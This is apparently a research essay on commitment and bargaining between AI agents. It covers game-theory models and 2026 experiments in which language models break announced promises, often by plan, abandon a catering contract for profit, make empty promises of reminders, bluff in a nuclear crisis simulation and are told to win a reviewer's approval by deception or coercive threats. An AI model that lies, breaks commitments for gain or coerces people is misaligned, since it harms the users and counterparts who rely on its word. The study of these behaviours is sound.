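
- In 16 per cent of cases neither can back down, and both get nothing.
- In 24 per cent only the other can back down, so the greedy bargainer gets 75.
- In 24 per cent only the greedy bargainer can back down, and it accepts the 50 it was offered.
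- In 36 per cent both can. Each takes what the other offered and they split the remainder, which gives the greedy bargainer 62.5.

It averages 52.5, so the even split is unstable. In one equilibrium both demand 70, fail to agree 16 per cent of the time and average 42 each. Dutta proves that if the chance of being unable to back down is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failing to agree. When the chance is high, demanding too much is riskier and an equilibrium without conflict typically exists, although bad ones remain. Unreliable commitment devices can therefore cause conflict that more reliable ones would deter.

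A 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen gives a bleaker result. As summarised in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), incompatible commitments may be unavoidable if bargainers can attempt them only before negotiations and cannot reverse them, and if an attempt requires little sacrifice but doesn't always succeed.

Suppose the bargainers are dividing 10 and will split it equally if neither is committed. Paying to commit to 5 or less is pointless, because a bargainer that stays flexible does at least as well for free. Both therefore know that any commitment the other makes will be for more than 5. Two such commitments always clash because they add up to more than 10, so the size of a demand matters only when the other side is not committed. In that case it is best to demand all 10.

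Suppose each attempt to commit to taking everything succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Before subtracting the small cost of an attempt, a bargainer whose counterpart is trying this averages 1.8 by trying it too and 1 by staying flexible. If the counterpart stays flexible, the bargainer averages 9 by trying and 5 by staying flexible. The commitment device therefore creates a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both try and 64 per cent of negotiations fail.

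The problem remains even if commitments never fail. There are then equilibria in which one side commits to demanding everything and the other gives in, and another in which each side decides at random whether to commit. In the random equilibrium, if committing lowers a side's payoff by 0.1, each side commits 98 per cent of the time and they clash in 96 per cent of negotiations. If it lowers the payoff by 1, they clash in 64 per cent. Clashes are much more common than in Chicken because a bargainer that gives in to a demand for everything gets nothing, so by fighting it loses only the payoff it gave up to commit.

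Dutta objects to the assumption in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model that a bargainer whose attempt to commit fails must back down, whatever the other side does. It is easy to imagine a device that forces someone to stick to a demand, but harder to see what would force someone to abandon it. A bargainer that can back down but doesn't have to will hold firm if it sees the other side yielding. An AI agent that re-plans has the same choice, so the model may exaggerate how attractive extreme demands are to it.

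### When backing down has a known price

Commitment is much less likely to make negotiations fail if both sides know what they would lose by backing down. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), each bargainer commits to a share and can later revoke the commitment at a loss. Under certain assumptions about these losses, there is only one equilibrium, and a bargainer gets a larger share if it would lose more from further concessions. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) summarizes this line of work as showing that, when bargainers know these losses and can choose whether to back down, commitment typically affects who gets what without causing negotiations to fail.

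This isn't entirely reassuring, because it means an agent that re-plans freely gets less. The operators on both sides therefore have a reason to make re-planning costlier, for example by staking money on the outcome. If they keep these arrangements private, Crawford's model applies again.

Demanding more can also backfire by strengthening the other side's commitment. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, assumes that bargainers incur a larger penalty for larger concessions. Suppose B has demanded 50 out of 100 and loses 1 for each unit it concedes. If A demands 60, B can accept 40, lose 10 for conceding, and keep 30. If A demands 80, B would accept 20 and lose 30, which is worse than getting nothing, so B holds out. In Dutta's model, bargainers agree immediately if they would always renegotiate their way out of a pointless delay. If they cannot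 do this, they may start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

How long a commitment lasts also matters. In Miettinen and Perea's model, bargainers take turns making offers, and every commitment expires at the end of a round. The first proposer has no reason to commit, because it can see what the other side insists on and offer exactly that. They agree at once, and the other side gets slightly more than half. Longer-lasting commitments cause delay. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments lapse at random times, and the bargainers begin with incompatible demands and wait for one commitment to lapse. The eventual deal is more equal when commitments lapse faster.

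Larger groups face more trouble if everyone has to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that a unanimity rule always allows an inefficient equilibrium, while under any majority rule every equilibrium is efficient. This is presumably because a majority can leave out anyone who demands too much.

### When a deal sets a precedent

When agents deal with each other repeatedly, one concession may lead to demands for another. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, models this with two players who divide a new unit of surplus in every period. Each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a share between half and all of it. If their commitments clash, they lose that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they divide it as they did in the most recent period without a clash.

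When players' actions cannot affect this starting point, the two-step argument above applies, and nobody ever commits to less than everything. When deals do set precedents, Pei proves that in some equilibria the players share the surplus equally in almost all periods. The theorem holds in the limit as players become very patient and the cost of committing shrinks to zero. It also assumes that each extra unit is worth less to a player the more it already has, and that the initial division gives both players something. In these equilibria, the players never reach a point where renegotiating would appreciably benefit them both.

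This works because committing to half protects a player against losing everything. If a player stays flexible to save the small cost of committing and the other claims the whole surplus, that claim becomes the precedent for later periods. Each player therefore commits to half almost every time, because even a very small chance that the other will demand everything justifies the cost.

Pei proves that fair division can be an equilibrium when commitment is cheap, but does not show whether players would reach it. The same game also has bad equilibria.

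### Assistants that bargain against people

The agents in these models have equal powers. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, worry about encounters in which one side is much better at committing. If an assistant can commit faster and more firmly than a person, it could get its way at that person's expense, and its user could coerce others with it.

For example, a landlord's AI assistant might tell a tenant that the rent is going up by 15 per cent, that the offer expires in an hour and that nobody can now change the figure. If moving would cost the tenant more than the increase, the tenant does best to pay. A human agent might say the same, but the tenant could reasonably hope that an angry phone call would change the agent's mind.

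The tenant could get an assistant too, which would restore some balance but might also start a commitment race between the two assistants. Not everyone will have an equally good assistant, and Gabriel and colleagues warn more generally that assistants may give their users abilities that remain unavailable to other people. As in Project Deal, people with weaker assistants might not notice their disadvantage.

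### Reasons not to race

Gabriel and colleagues also recognise that commitment devices help agents cooperate. Without them the prepaid supplier would find no customers, so a ban would prevent good deals as well as races to commit first. A more selective approach would support only commitments that both sides accept. A supplier and a buyer would both sign a delivery contract, but no driver would agree to let the other driver lock their own wheel. This approach would make it harder to win a race, but agents could still bind themselves by other means.

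An agent that commits early also gives up the chance to learn. Suppose an agent can secure 5 now. Another day's study would reveal a deal worth 6, but if the other agent commits first, it will get only 1. Waiting is better on average if the chance of the other agent committing first is below 20 per cent. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh the value of learning, but argues that the fear of being second will still make them commit sooner than is good for them collectively. Each agent's haste also makes waiting riskier for the other.

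A third reply is that agents can refuse to reward early committers. Kokotajlo did not comply when a friend announced during a board game that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. In Chicken, an agent doesn't have to refuse every time. If it goes straight with probability *r* when the other driver has locked the wheel, the other driver gets 5 − 15*r* from locking and 3 from waiting. Locking is therefore worse than waiting once *r* exceeds 2/15, or about 13 per cent.

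But this policy of refusal is itself a commitment, and it works only if the other driver knows about it before deciding. If the other driver locks its wheel anyway, the agent also has to keep to the policy when it re-plans. Two agents that both refuse to reward bullies can still fight if they disagree about what counts as bullying, as in the computing-time example.

Experiments with people give some reason for optimism. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One proposed a division and the other could accept or reject it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first make an irrevocable commitment to a minimum. A purely selfish responder should insist on 10, because the proposer would get no more than the remaining 2 by disagreeing. Responders instead committed to roughly half, and they stayed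 even closer to half when both sides could commit. By the later rounds, pairs lost almost no money to disagreement in either version with commitment, whereas rejections remained a problem when nobody could commit.

Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this restraint. If so, the result depends on norms that an AI agent told to maximise its user's profit may not follow.

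### A delay before commitments bind

A proposal called Boomerang would let agents commit quickly but give them time to discover a clash. It needs a shared system for recording commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body, that can establish who published first. It works as follows:

1. An agent publishes a commitment. It becomes binding only after a fixed delay, say one minute.
2. Before the minute is up, the agent decides whether to confirm or withdraw. It submits this decision in encrypted form, so that nobody else can read it and the agent cannot change it later.
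3. When the minute is over, the agent reveals its decision. If anyone else finds out earlier, that person or agent can cancel the commitment. This is meant to stop agents from making their commitments credible before the delay ends.
4. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own deadline comes later.

Suppose two drivers publish commitments to go straight, one a second after the other. The first must decide unconditionally whether to confirm, but the second can submit the decision "withdraw if the first driver confirms". If the first then confirms, the second swerves, so the first gets 5 and the second gets 1, instead of the −10 each would get if both went straight.

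Under an optional fifth rule, the second agent can let the first make its decision conditional on what the second later decides. This helps when both can see a better deal. In the proposal's example, the winner gets 10, and the loser gets −20 because swerving ruins the paint on his car. The loser offers to stop, admit defeat and pay the winner 1 if the winner stops too. The winner would then get 11 instead of 10, and the loser −1 instead of −20. Without the fifth rule, the winner would have to withdraw first and trust the loser to keep his word.

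Boomerang does not end the race, because agents still gain by publishing first. If both drivers are equally fast and whoever publishes second always yields, each averages 3, which is better than the 2.69 of the secret race. But if one is reliably faster, it gets 5 every time and the other gets 1. An assistant with a quicker connection would then have a permanent advantage over its rivals and over anyone bargaining without an assistant. Since agents can withdraw commitments without penalty, they might also publish large numbers of them just to reserve an early place.

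The delay can also start another race. An agent that submits its encrypted decision immediately suggests that it does not intend to withdraw, so each agent has a reason to submit first. To prevent this, the proposal would accept decisions only after part of the delay has passed. It includes no firm solution for the case where an agent announces its decision openly and pays a trustworthy third party to encrypt and submit it, which would make the commitment credible before the deadline.

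The second driver might also confirm unconditionally, hoping to frighten the first into withdrawing or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. And agents can avoid the delay by committing outside the system. The proposal relies on the shared system being so much easier to use or more credible that few agents would want to commit outside it, and an agent that already has a better way of committing would have little reason to join.

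## Whether language models keep promises that nobody enforces

An agent that reliably kept its promises would need none of these devices. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language models keep promises when breaking them carries no penalty. The models often broke their promises, at rates that depended heavily on the model and the situation.

The reason for a breach matters too, because the remedies differ even though the buyer loses 10 in every case. The prepaid supplier might never have meant to ship the goods. It might have meant to ship them and changed its mind once the money arrived, which is reversion. Or it might have been unable to ship them, for instance because nobody had connected it to the warehouse's ordering system. If the buyer could read the supplier's plans at the time of the promise, it would catch a lie but not a later change of mind. A large enough deposit would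 deter both. A supplier with no access to the warehouse would still deliver nothing, but the deposit would give its operator a reason to check what the agent can do before it promises anything.

To tell these causes apart, an experimenter needs a promise the agent itself made, a record of what it intended at the time, and a task it could perform. Most experiments lack at least one of these.

### Announcements the models did not choose

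Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six single-round games. In one, the Diner's Dilemma, players split the bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In another, the El Farol Bar game, going out is fun only if fewer than half the players go. Each model read what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose privately what to do. On average, the models' choices differed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 29 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, 68 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and between 54 and 67 per cent for the other seven.

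But the researchers, not the models, wrote these announcements. Each model's prompt contained the words "You publicly announced" followed by an action. This gave every model the same choices and let the researchers test every possible combination of announcements.

A sensible agent would never bring about some of those combinations. In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. If a model has "announced" 5 and another player has announced 0, the model loses 10 by keeping its word and helps nobody. In the Public Goods game, where players contribute tokens to a common pool, a model that always contributes nothing breaks every announcement except one of zero. The 56.6 per cent therefore partly measures how often the researchers' announcements differed from what the models would have done anyway.

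This experiment shows that a promise recorded in the prompt has limited influence on a model told to maximise its payoff. This matters in practice because an agent may have to keep promises made by a human colleague or by the model its operator previously used. The experiment can't show whether a model lied or changed its mind, because the models had formed no intention. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. This is plausible, but a model that writes its own announcements can avoid making promises it would not keep.

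When a model could raise its own payoff by breaking an announcement without lowering the group's payoff, it did so 73 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when the gain would come at the group's expense. Both figures assume that the other players keep their word. The gap may not reflect consideration for others, because the two kinds of opportunity arise in different games. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, every profitable breach harms the group.

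Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches. Most models usually showed no sign that they knew they were breaking a promise. The researchers conclude that the main problem is unreflective payoff-seeking rather than deliberate deception. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the prompt asked only for an action and brief reasoning, and a model might have little to say about a promise it never made.

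### Plans recorded before the announcement

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round:

1. Each agent wrote a private plan that stated what it intended to do and what it would announce.
2. The agents made their announcements one after another, and each could see the earlier ones.
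3. Each agent read all the announcements and chose its action.

Afterwards, the agents rated each other's trustworthiness, and they saw their own ratings again when they planned the next round.

If an agent's plan already contradicts its announcement, the agent never meant what it announced. If the plan matches the announcement but the action differs, the agent changed its mind. Inability cannot explain a broken promise, because every action is always available.

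The table covers groups of five copies of one model. The first figure in each cell is the share of announcements that the agents did not follow. The figure in brackets, calculated from the published rates, is the share of those breaches that were already in the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (over 99%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (over 99%) |
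| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Agents had planned about 80 per cent of these breaches before they made the announcement, and well over 90 per cent where breaches were most common. Most of the broken promises in this experiment were therefore insincere from the start, and re-planning explains only a minority of them.

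None of the models was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link but broke 62 per cent in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Its record in Weakest Link is limited evidence of honesty, because an agent in that game does best by making its full effort if it expects the others to do the same.

GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma is the main exception to the pattern of planned breaches. In this game a volunteer gets 0, and everyone else gets 1 as long as somebody volunteers. If nobody does, each of the five players loses 5. GPT-5.2 broke 10 per cent of its announcements in the first round and more than 30 per cent in every round from the fourth onwards, but it had planned hardly any of these breaches. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to free-ride once other agents showed that they were willing to volunteer. Five copies of the same model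 can easily all do this in the same round, which leaves no volunteer. The agents averaged −0.73 per round, although each could have guaranteed itself 0 by volunteering.

Planned breaches were also a minority for GPT-5.2 in the El Farol Bar game, for Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma and for Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons, where players catch fish from a lake that collapses if they take too many. In all three games, an agent's best choice depends on what the others do, so hearing their announcements gives it a reason to reconsider. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, the selfish choice gives an agent the best result whatever the others do. The announcements give it no reason to change its choice, and it can decide to break a promise before making it. Whether a broken promise looks like a lie or a change of mind may therefore depend as much on the game as on the model.

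### Breaches that hurt nobody, and honesty that helps nobody

Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2 both broke nearly all their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, but with opposite results. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish every time and got 2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which got them almost the 3 each available from full cooperation. Nobody at the table wanted the others to order the expensive dish, so the Llama agents' announcements were not assurances. Even so, these agents gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings evidently reflected whether agents did what they had announced rather than whether their actions helped anyone.

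The same habit was less useful in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the first round, 98 per cent of the Llama agents broke their announcements and the average payoff was −5, the lowest possible. None of the agents volunteered, so nearly all of them must have offered to.

A falling breach rate can be equally misleading. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6 per cent in the second. They ordered nearly the same dishes in both rounds but stopped announcing the cheap one. In Public Goods, by contrast, Claude's breach rate fell from 100 to 8 per cent while its average contribution, judging by the payoffs, rose from nothing to about two of its five tokens. GPT-5.2 became just as truthful in that game, but mostly by announcing that it would contribute nothing and then doing so.

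Results varied widely in mixed groups. When a single Llama agent announced first in the Diner's Dilemma, it earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. But two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. A company that tested only one of these combinations could misjudge which model was at risk.

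All the figures on planned breaches are based on what the agents wrote in their private plans. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this text may not reflect how a model makes its choice. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

### Keeping a contract for eleven weeks

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim to study longer agreements. A customer hires a caterer for 11 weeks. The customer pays in six of these weeks, and in the five weeks in between, the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, orders arrive incomplete and stocks spoil. Nothing enforces the contract, and the two sides cannot communicate once it takes effect.

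The researchers compared language models with three computed strategies, which also served as opponents:

- A rational complier does the best it can for itself within the terms of the contract, and keeps to them whatever the other side does.
- A rational exploiter takes advantage of a complier. As a customer it pays nothing, and as a caterer it delivers nothing.
- A rational conditional complier keeps to the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops.

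Sajja and colleagues defend compliance as rational partly on the basis of resolute choice.

The researchers wrote 180 contracts, which varied in how hard they were to fulfil and in what they allowed if a delivery fell short, and ran 4,860 games. The language models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of them had negotiated the contract it had to perform, but the researchers told each model in its prompt that it had. This experiment too therefore tests promises that the models did not make.

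GPT-5.6 Sol was the least reliable customer. Against a caterer that complied conditionally, it was the first to breach in 90 per cent of games, usually by withholding the last payment after the last delivery. Yet it met its obligations in 83 per cent of weeks, almost exactly the rate of a customer that makes five payments out of six. It ended up about $22 better off than the conditional complier in the same role.

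Withholding only the last payment is close to the best possible response to a conditional complier. Each earlier payment kept the deliveries coming, but no delivery depended on the last one. Unlike the players in Wyse and colleagues' trading game, a customer that has received its last delivery has nothing left to lose by not paying. The contract could instead require full payment before the last delivery, but the caterer would then be tempted not to make that delivery.

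The caterers' results against a conditionally complying customer were as follows:

| Caterer | Games in which it breached first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.70 |
| Rational conditional complier | 2.8% | $49.00 |

In the clearest case of re-planning, a Claude Opus 5 agent acting as a caterer delivered everything it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then worked out that giving up those payments would be cheaper than finishing the work, and stopped delivering.

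Suppose a caterer has a contract to make five deliveries for $100, and each delivery costs it $12. After four deliveries, the customer has paid $92 and will pay the other $8 after the fifth. The caterer will make $40 if it finishes and $44 if it stops now, so an agent that considers only future costs and payments will stop. Under Gauthier's test it should finish, because without a contract it would have made nothing. The customer could remove the incentive to stop by holding back more than $12 until the end, provided the caterer trusted the customer to pay it.

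### Lying, re-planning or falling short

Sajja and colleagues used a language model to help analyse the agents' reasoning. In this preliminary analysis, 93.6 per cent of the customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 55.6 per cent of the caterers'. The difference makes sense because a customer with money in its account can always pay, while a caterer can run out of basil. But bad luck alone explains little of the breaching, since the conditional complier breached in only 2.8 per cent of games as a caterer, and the models still breached at similar rates when the contracts were easier to fulfil.

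Calling a breach "deliberate" does not show when the agent decided on it. A customer that withholds the last payment may have planned to since week one, or may have changed its mind in week 11. ContractSim cannot separate these cases as clearly as *When Agents Lie* did, because it did not ask agents to write down a plan at the start. The Claude caterer is an exception because its recorded reasoning shows that it made a new calculation partway through the contract.

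Inability to comply might be a larger problem when models negotiate their own contracts. In another part of the study, the models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. On average, two agents doing their best to comply could fulfil the resulting contracts 90 per cent of the time. None of the contracts included a clause for deliveries that fell short, although models did add such clauses when a prompt suggested it.

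Models mostly stopped cooperating with a partner that cheated them, but not always quickly. As a caterer for a customer that never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol spent nothing, while Claude Opus 5 lost an average of $19.60 before it stopped serving the customer. Claude was the slowest of the three models to stop, and it was also the most likely to cheat an honest customer.

### What a sentence in the prompt can change

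The default prompt told customers to maximise their own utility and caterers to maximise their profit. It asked them to perform the contract but did not forbid them to break it. A caterer that stopped delivering when stopping became profitable was arguably following its instructions.

In further runs, Sajja and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt. In one version, they told the agent to avoid breaking the contract unless the other side had done so, and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to break it. In another, they told the agent that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts if it breached. The models breached first in 16 to 90 per cent of games without these additions, depending on the model and its role, and in 2.8 to 13.1 per cent with them. Advice to plan for several possible outcomes, with no mention of keeping the contract, made no significant difference.

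Keeping the contract cost the agents money. With both additions, customers' results fell towards those of the conditional complier, as one would expect if most of their advantage had come from cheating. Caterers did considerably worse than the conditional complier. They may have bought extra ingredients to be safe, though the results do not establish this.

This is encouraging for operators that want honest agents, but less so for counterparts, who normally can't read an agent's prompt. The operator gains from leaving the sentence out, so the temptation to cheat has moved from the agent to its operator. The agents in the experiment also had no future dealings to lose, and an agent that works this out may ignore the warning about future contracts.

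### Promises an agent has no means to keep

Like the supplier with no access to a warehouse, an everyday chatbot may promise something it is unable to do. For example, it may offer to remind a user about the rent tomorrow, but if it runs only when the user writes to it, no reminder will come.

To measure how often this happens, *Empty Commitments* uses 293 requests that invite promises about the future, such as reminders, callbacks and alerts when a task finishes. It tests four fairly small models that anyone can download and, separately, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Some versions of the assistant had no tools, while others could schedule tasks, store memories or pass requests to human staff.

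With no tools and no information about what they could do, the small models gave a bad answer 45.9 per cent of the time, either promising something impossible or claiming to have done something they had not. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 4.4 per cent of the time. It mostly declined or asked the user a question.

Giving a model the right tool only partly solves the problem. Every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder and then failed to use its reminder tool. The agent could have kept such a promise, but because it scheduled no reminder, nothing will start it when the promise falls due. Even a scheduled reminder only ensures that the agent will run again. In a negotiation, an agent that had scheduled a delivery could still re-plan when the time came.

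The researchers tried three remedies:

- They told the model a few facts about its situation, for example that it could not act between messages. This nearly halved the small models' failures when they had no useful tools, but did nothing when a scheduler was available.
- They instructed the model to use the right tool or admit that it could not help. This removed most failures, but it also caused the most refusals of requests that the model could have carried out.
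- They had a second system check each reply and rewrite the faulty ones. This removed even more failures and caused fewer needless refusals.

These figures do not show how often users receive empty promises. The researchers searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for suitable requests and found none that passed review. They took 140 requests from voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages, and wrote templates for the other 153. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the answers, including its own.

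For agents that trade, being unable to keep a promise may be the easiest cause of breach to prevent. Ability depends on the agent's tools and on when it runs, which its operator can check before letting it negotiate. It is much harder to check whether the agent will still choose to keep the promise a week later.

### Why deployed agents may behave differently

In every game described here, the models were told to pursue their own payoff. Companies usually also tell their agents to do other things, such as follow store policy or treat customers fairly. The experiments may therefore overstate how often a typical agent would cheat, though they may be more accurate for an agent whose operator cares only about profit.

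The experiments also made promises unusually hard to forget. In both of Shi and colleagues' studies, the prompt repeated the announcement when the model chose its action, and ContractSim kept the full contract in the model's instructions for all 11 weeks. A deployed agent may have handled thousands of other messages since it made a promise, or its operator may have started a new copy with only a summary of the conversation. Such an agent could break a promise simply because it had forgotten making it.

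Models may also recognise textbook games like the Diner's Dilemma. A model that does might treat an announcement as just another move, as poker players treat a bluff, rather than as a promise. It could be more honest with a paying customer, or less honest if the stakes were higher.

The overall rates of broken promises depend on which situations the researchers included. In *When Agents Lie*, the three models together broke 74 per cent of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but 13 per cent in Weakest Link. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. A buyer deciding whether to pay in advance would learn more from how the supplier's agent has behaved in similar deals, under the same operator and with the same instructions.

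## Whether language models carry out threats and give in to them

An agent that can re-plan has as much reason to drop a failed threat as to break a promise. But if the target gives in, nobody finds out whether the threatener would have followed through, so testing whether models carry out threats requires separate evidence from testing whether they give in to them. Models might carry out threats that never make a target give in, or give in to threats that nobody would have carried out.

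### Signals and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a race for minerals, a plot to overthrow the government and a dispute that allies were watching as a test of resolve. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns.

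On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then declared a signal (the action it claimed it would take) and privately chose its real action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1000 but showed the models only descriptions. He counted a signal and an action as matching if their values were within 50 points. The models also rated each other's credibility.

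| Model | Matched its signal | Did less | Did more | Rivals rated its signals highly credible | Rivals rated them not credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 10.5% | 17.8% | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 52% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 25.8% | 24.2% | 21% | 21% |

A model that does less than it announced has bluffed, and if it announced a threat, the threat has failed. Doing more than it announced surprises its rival and may be just as dishonest, but gives the rival no reason to take the next threat lightly. Gemini did more than it announced about as often as it did less. It wrote in one game, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait", but it won only four of its twelve games against the other models, while Claude won eight and GPT-5.2 six.

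Under Payne's detailed rules, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted. The signals are therefore better evidence of whether a model does what it announces than of whether it carries out a threat after a refusal.

### Bluffs and surprises

Claude's signals were fairly accurate when it acted cautiously, matching 84 per cent of its actions with values below 200, a range that includes all conventional warfare. It went beyond what it had signalled in 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 and in 60 per cent of those above 500. On the fortieth and last turn of one game, it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy its rival's major cities.

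Claude bluffed in 13 per cent of cases at the low level, 3 per cent in the middle range and none in the highest. Payne seems to have sorted the cases by what Claude did rather than by what it had announced. If so, a nuclear threat that Claude dropped in favour of a conventional attack would count as a low-level action. We cannot tell from these figures how many of its nuclear threats Claude carried out.

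GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, but it escalated to nuclear weapons in a game with a 20-turn limit in which its government faced overthrow. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional offensive. On turn 19 it signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose to carry it out, and a simulated accident turned the campaign into an all-out nuclear attack. Its opponent, Gemini, had concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted a conventional attack.

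Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it meant to. Its recorded reasoning suggests a simpler explanation. GPT-5.2 was losing territory and had one turn left after this one, so it could not wait any longer. Like the caterer in ContractSim that stopped delivering near the end of its contract, it seems to have re-planned when holding back would no longer benefit it later.

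The same change appears across the tournament. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. The average value of its actions rose from 78 to 200. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he cannot fully isolate the effect of time pressure. Still, a rival that relied on GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour to predict its later actions would have been wrong.

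The models could also make conditional threats. GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude made 34. In one game, GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond with "appropriate measures" if Claude used nuclear weapons. Claude was already making a limited nuclear strike, and GPT-5.2 only announced that it was considering using its own nuclear weapons. The threat was so vague that almost any response would have fulfilled it, which left GPT-5.2 the room for judgement that Schelling warned against.

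### Accidents and the rules of the game

Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even an alert, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only the model whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. There were 46 accidents, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its rival about one. Rivals generally took them for deliberate aggression. An explanation might not have helped, because a model that had attacked on purpose would also have gained by claiming an accident.

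Some of the surprises in the table may be accidents. Payne's summary of turn 19 lists GPT-5.2's action as 1000, although it had chosen 725. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks happened this way, and Gemini launched the only deliberate one.

A larger problem is that carrying out a threat often benefited the model that made it. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear strikes damaged both sides' forces, but escalating could still be the best move. Many of the models' threats were therefore closer to what Schelling called warnings, and the game is a weak test of whether a model would carry out a threat when doing so would leave it worse off, as the agent in the lawsuit example would have to. An agent that followed Gauthier's later theory would usually drop such a threat once it had failed.

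The prompts also encouraged toughness. They told the models that they could lose their allies or their government if they backed down, and described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions. This shows that the instructions did not determine everything, but it does not show how a model would behave if the situation were not a role-played war and people could get hurt.

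### Whether the rivals backed down

Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats. After 77 of them, or 27 per cent, the rival acted less aggressively on the next turn. The rate was 29 per cent for Claude's threats and 27 per cent for GPT-5.2's, even though Payne found that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with action. Payne doesn't report how often rivals acted less aggressively when no threat had been made, so it is hard to say whether the threats had any effect.

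The models also never made a concession when they backed down, in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating action they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

Being believed did not make a rival yield either. When Claude played itself, both sides found each other highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, but played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. These are single games, but they suggest that what a rival expects an agent to do matters more than how firmly the rival expects it.

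### Threats against an automated reviewer

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes the baseline that Payne's study lacks. In three of its settings, one agent asks a reviewer to approve something the reviewer should reject: a product feature that violates data-protection law, code with a vulnerability, or a scientific report that departs from its registered plan. Six models sought approval and three reviewed the requests, with 100 runs for each combination. In the baseline runs, the agent seeking approval presented its request and accepted the decision. In other runs, the researchers told it to get approval by persuasion, deception or "coercive threats".

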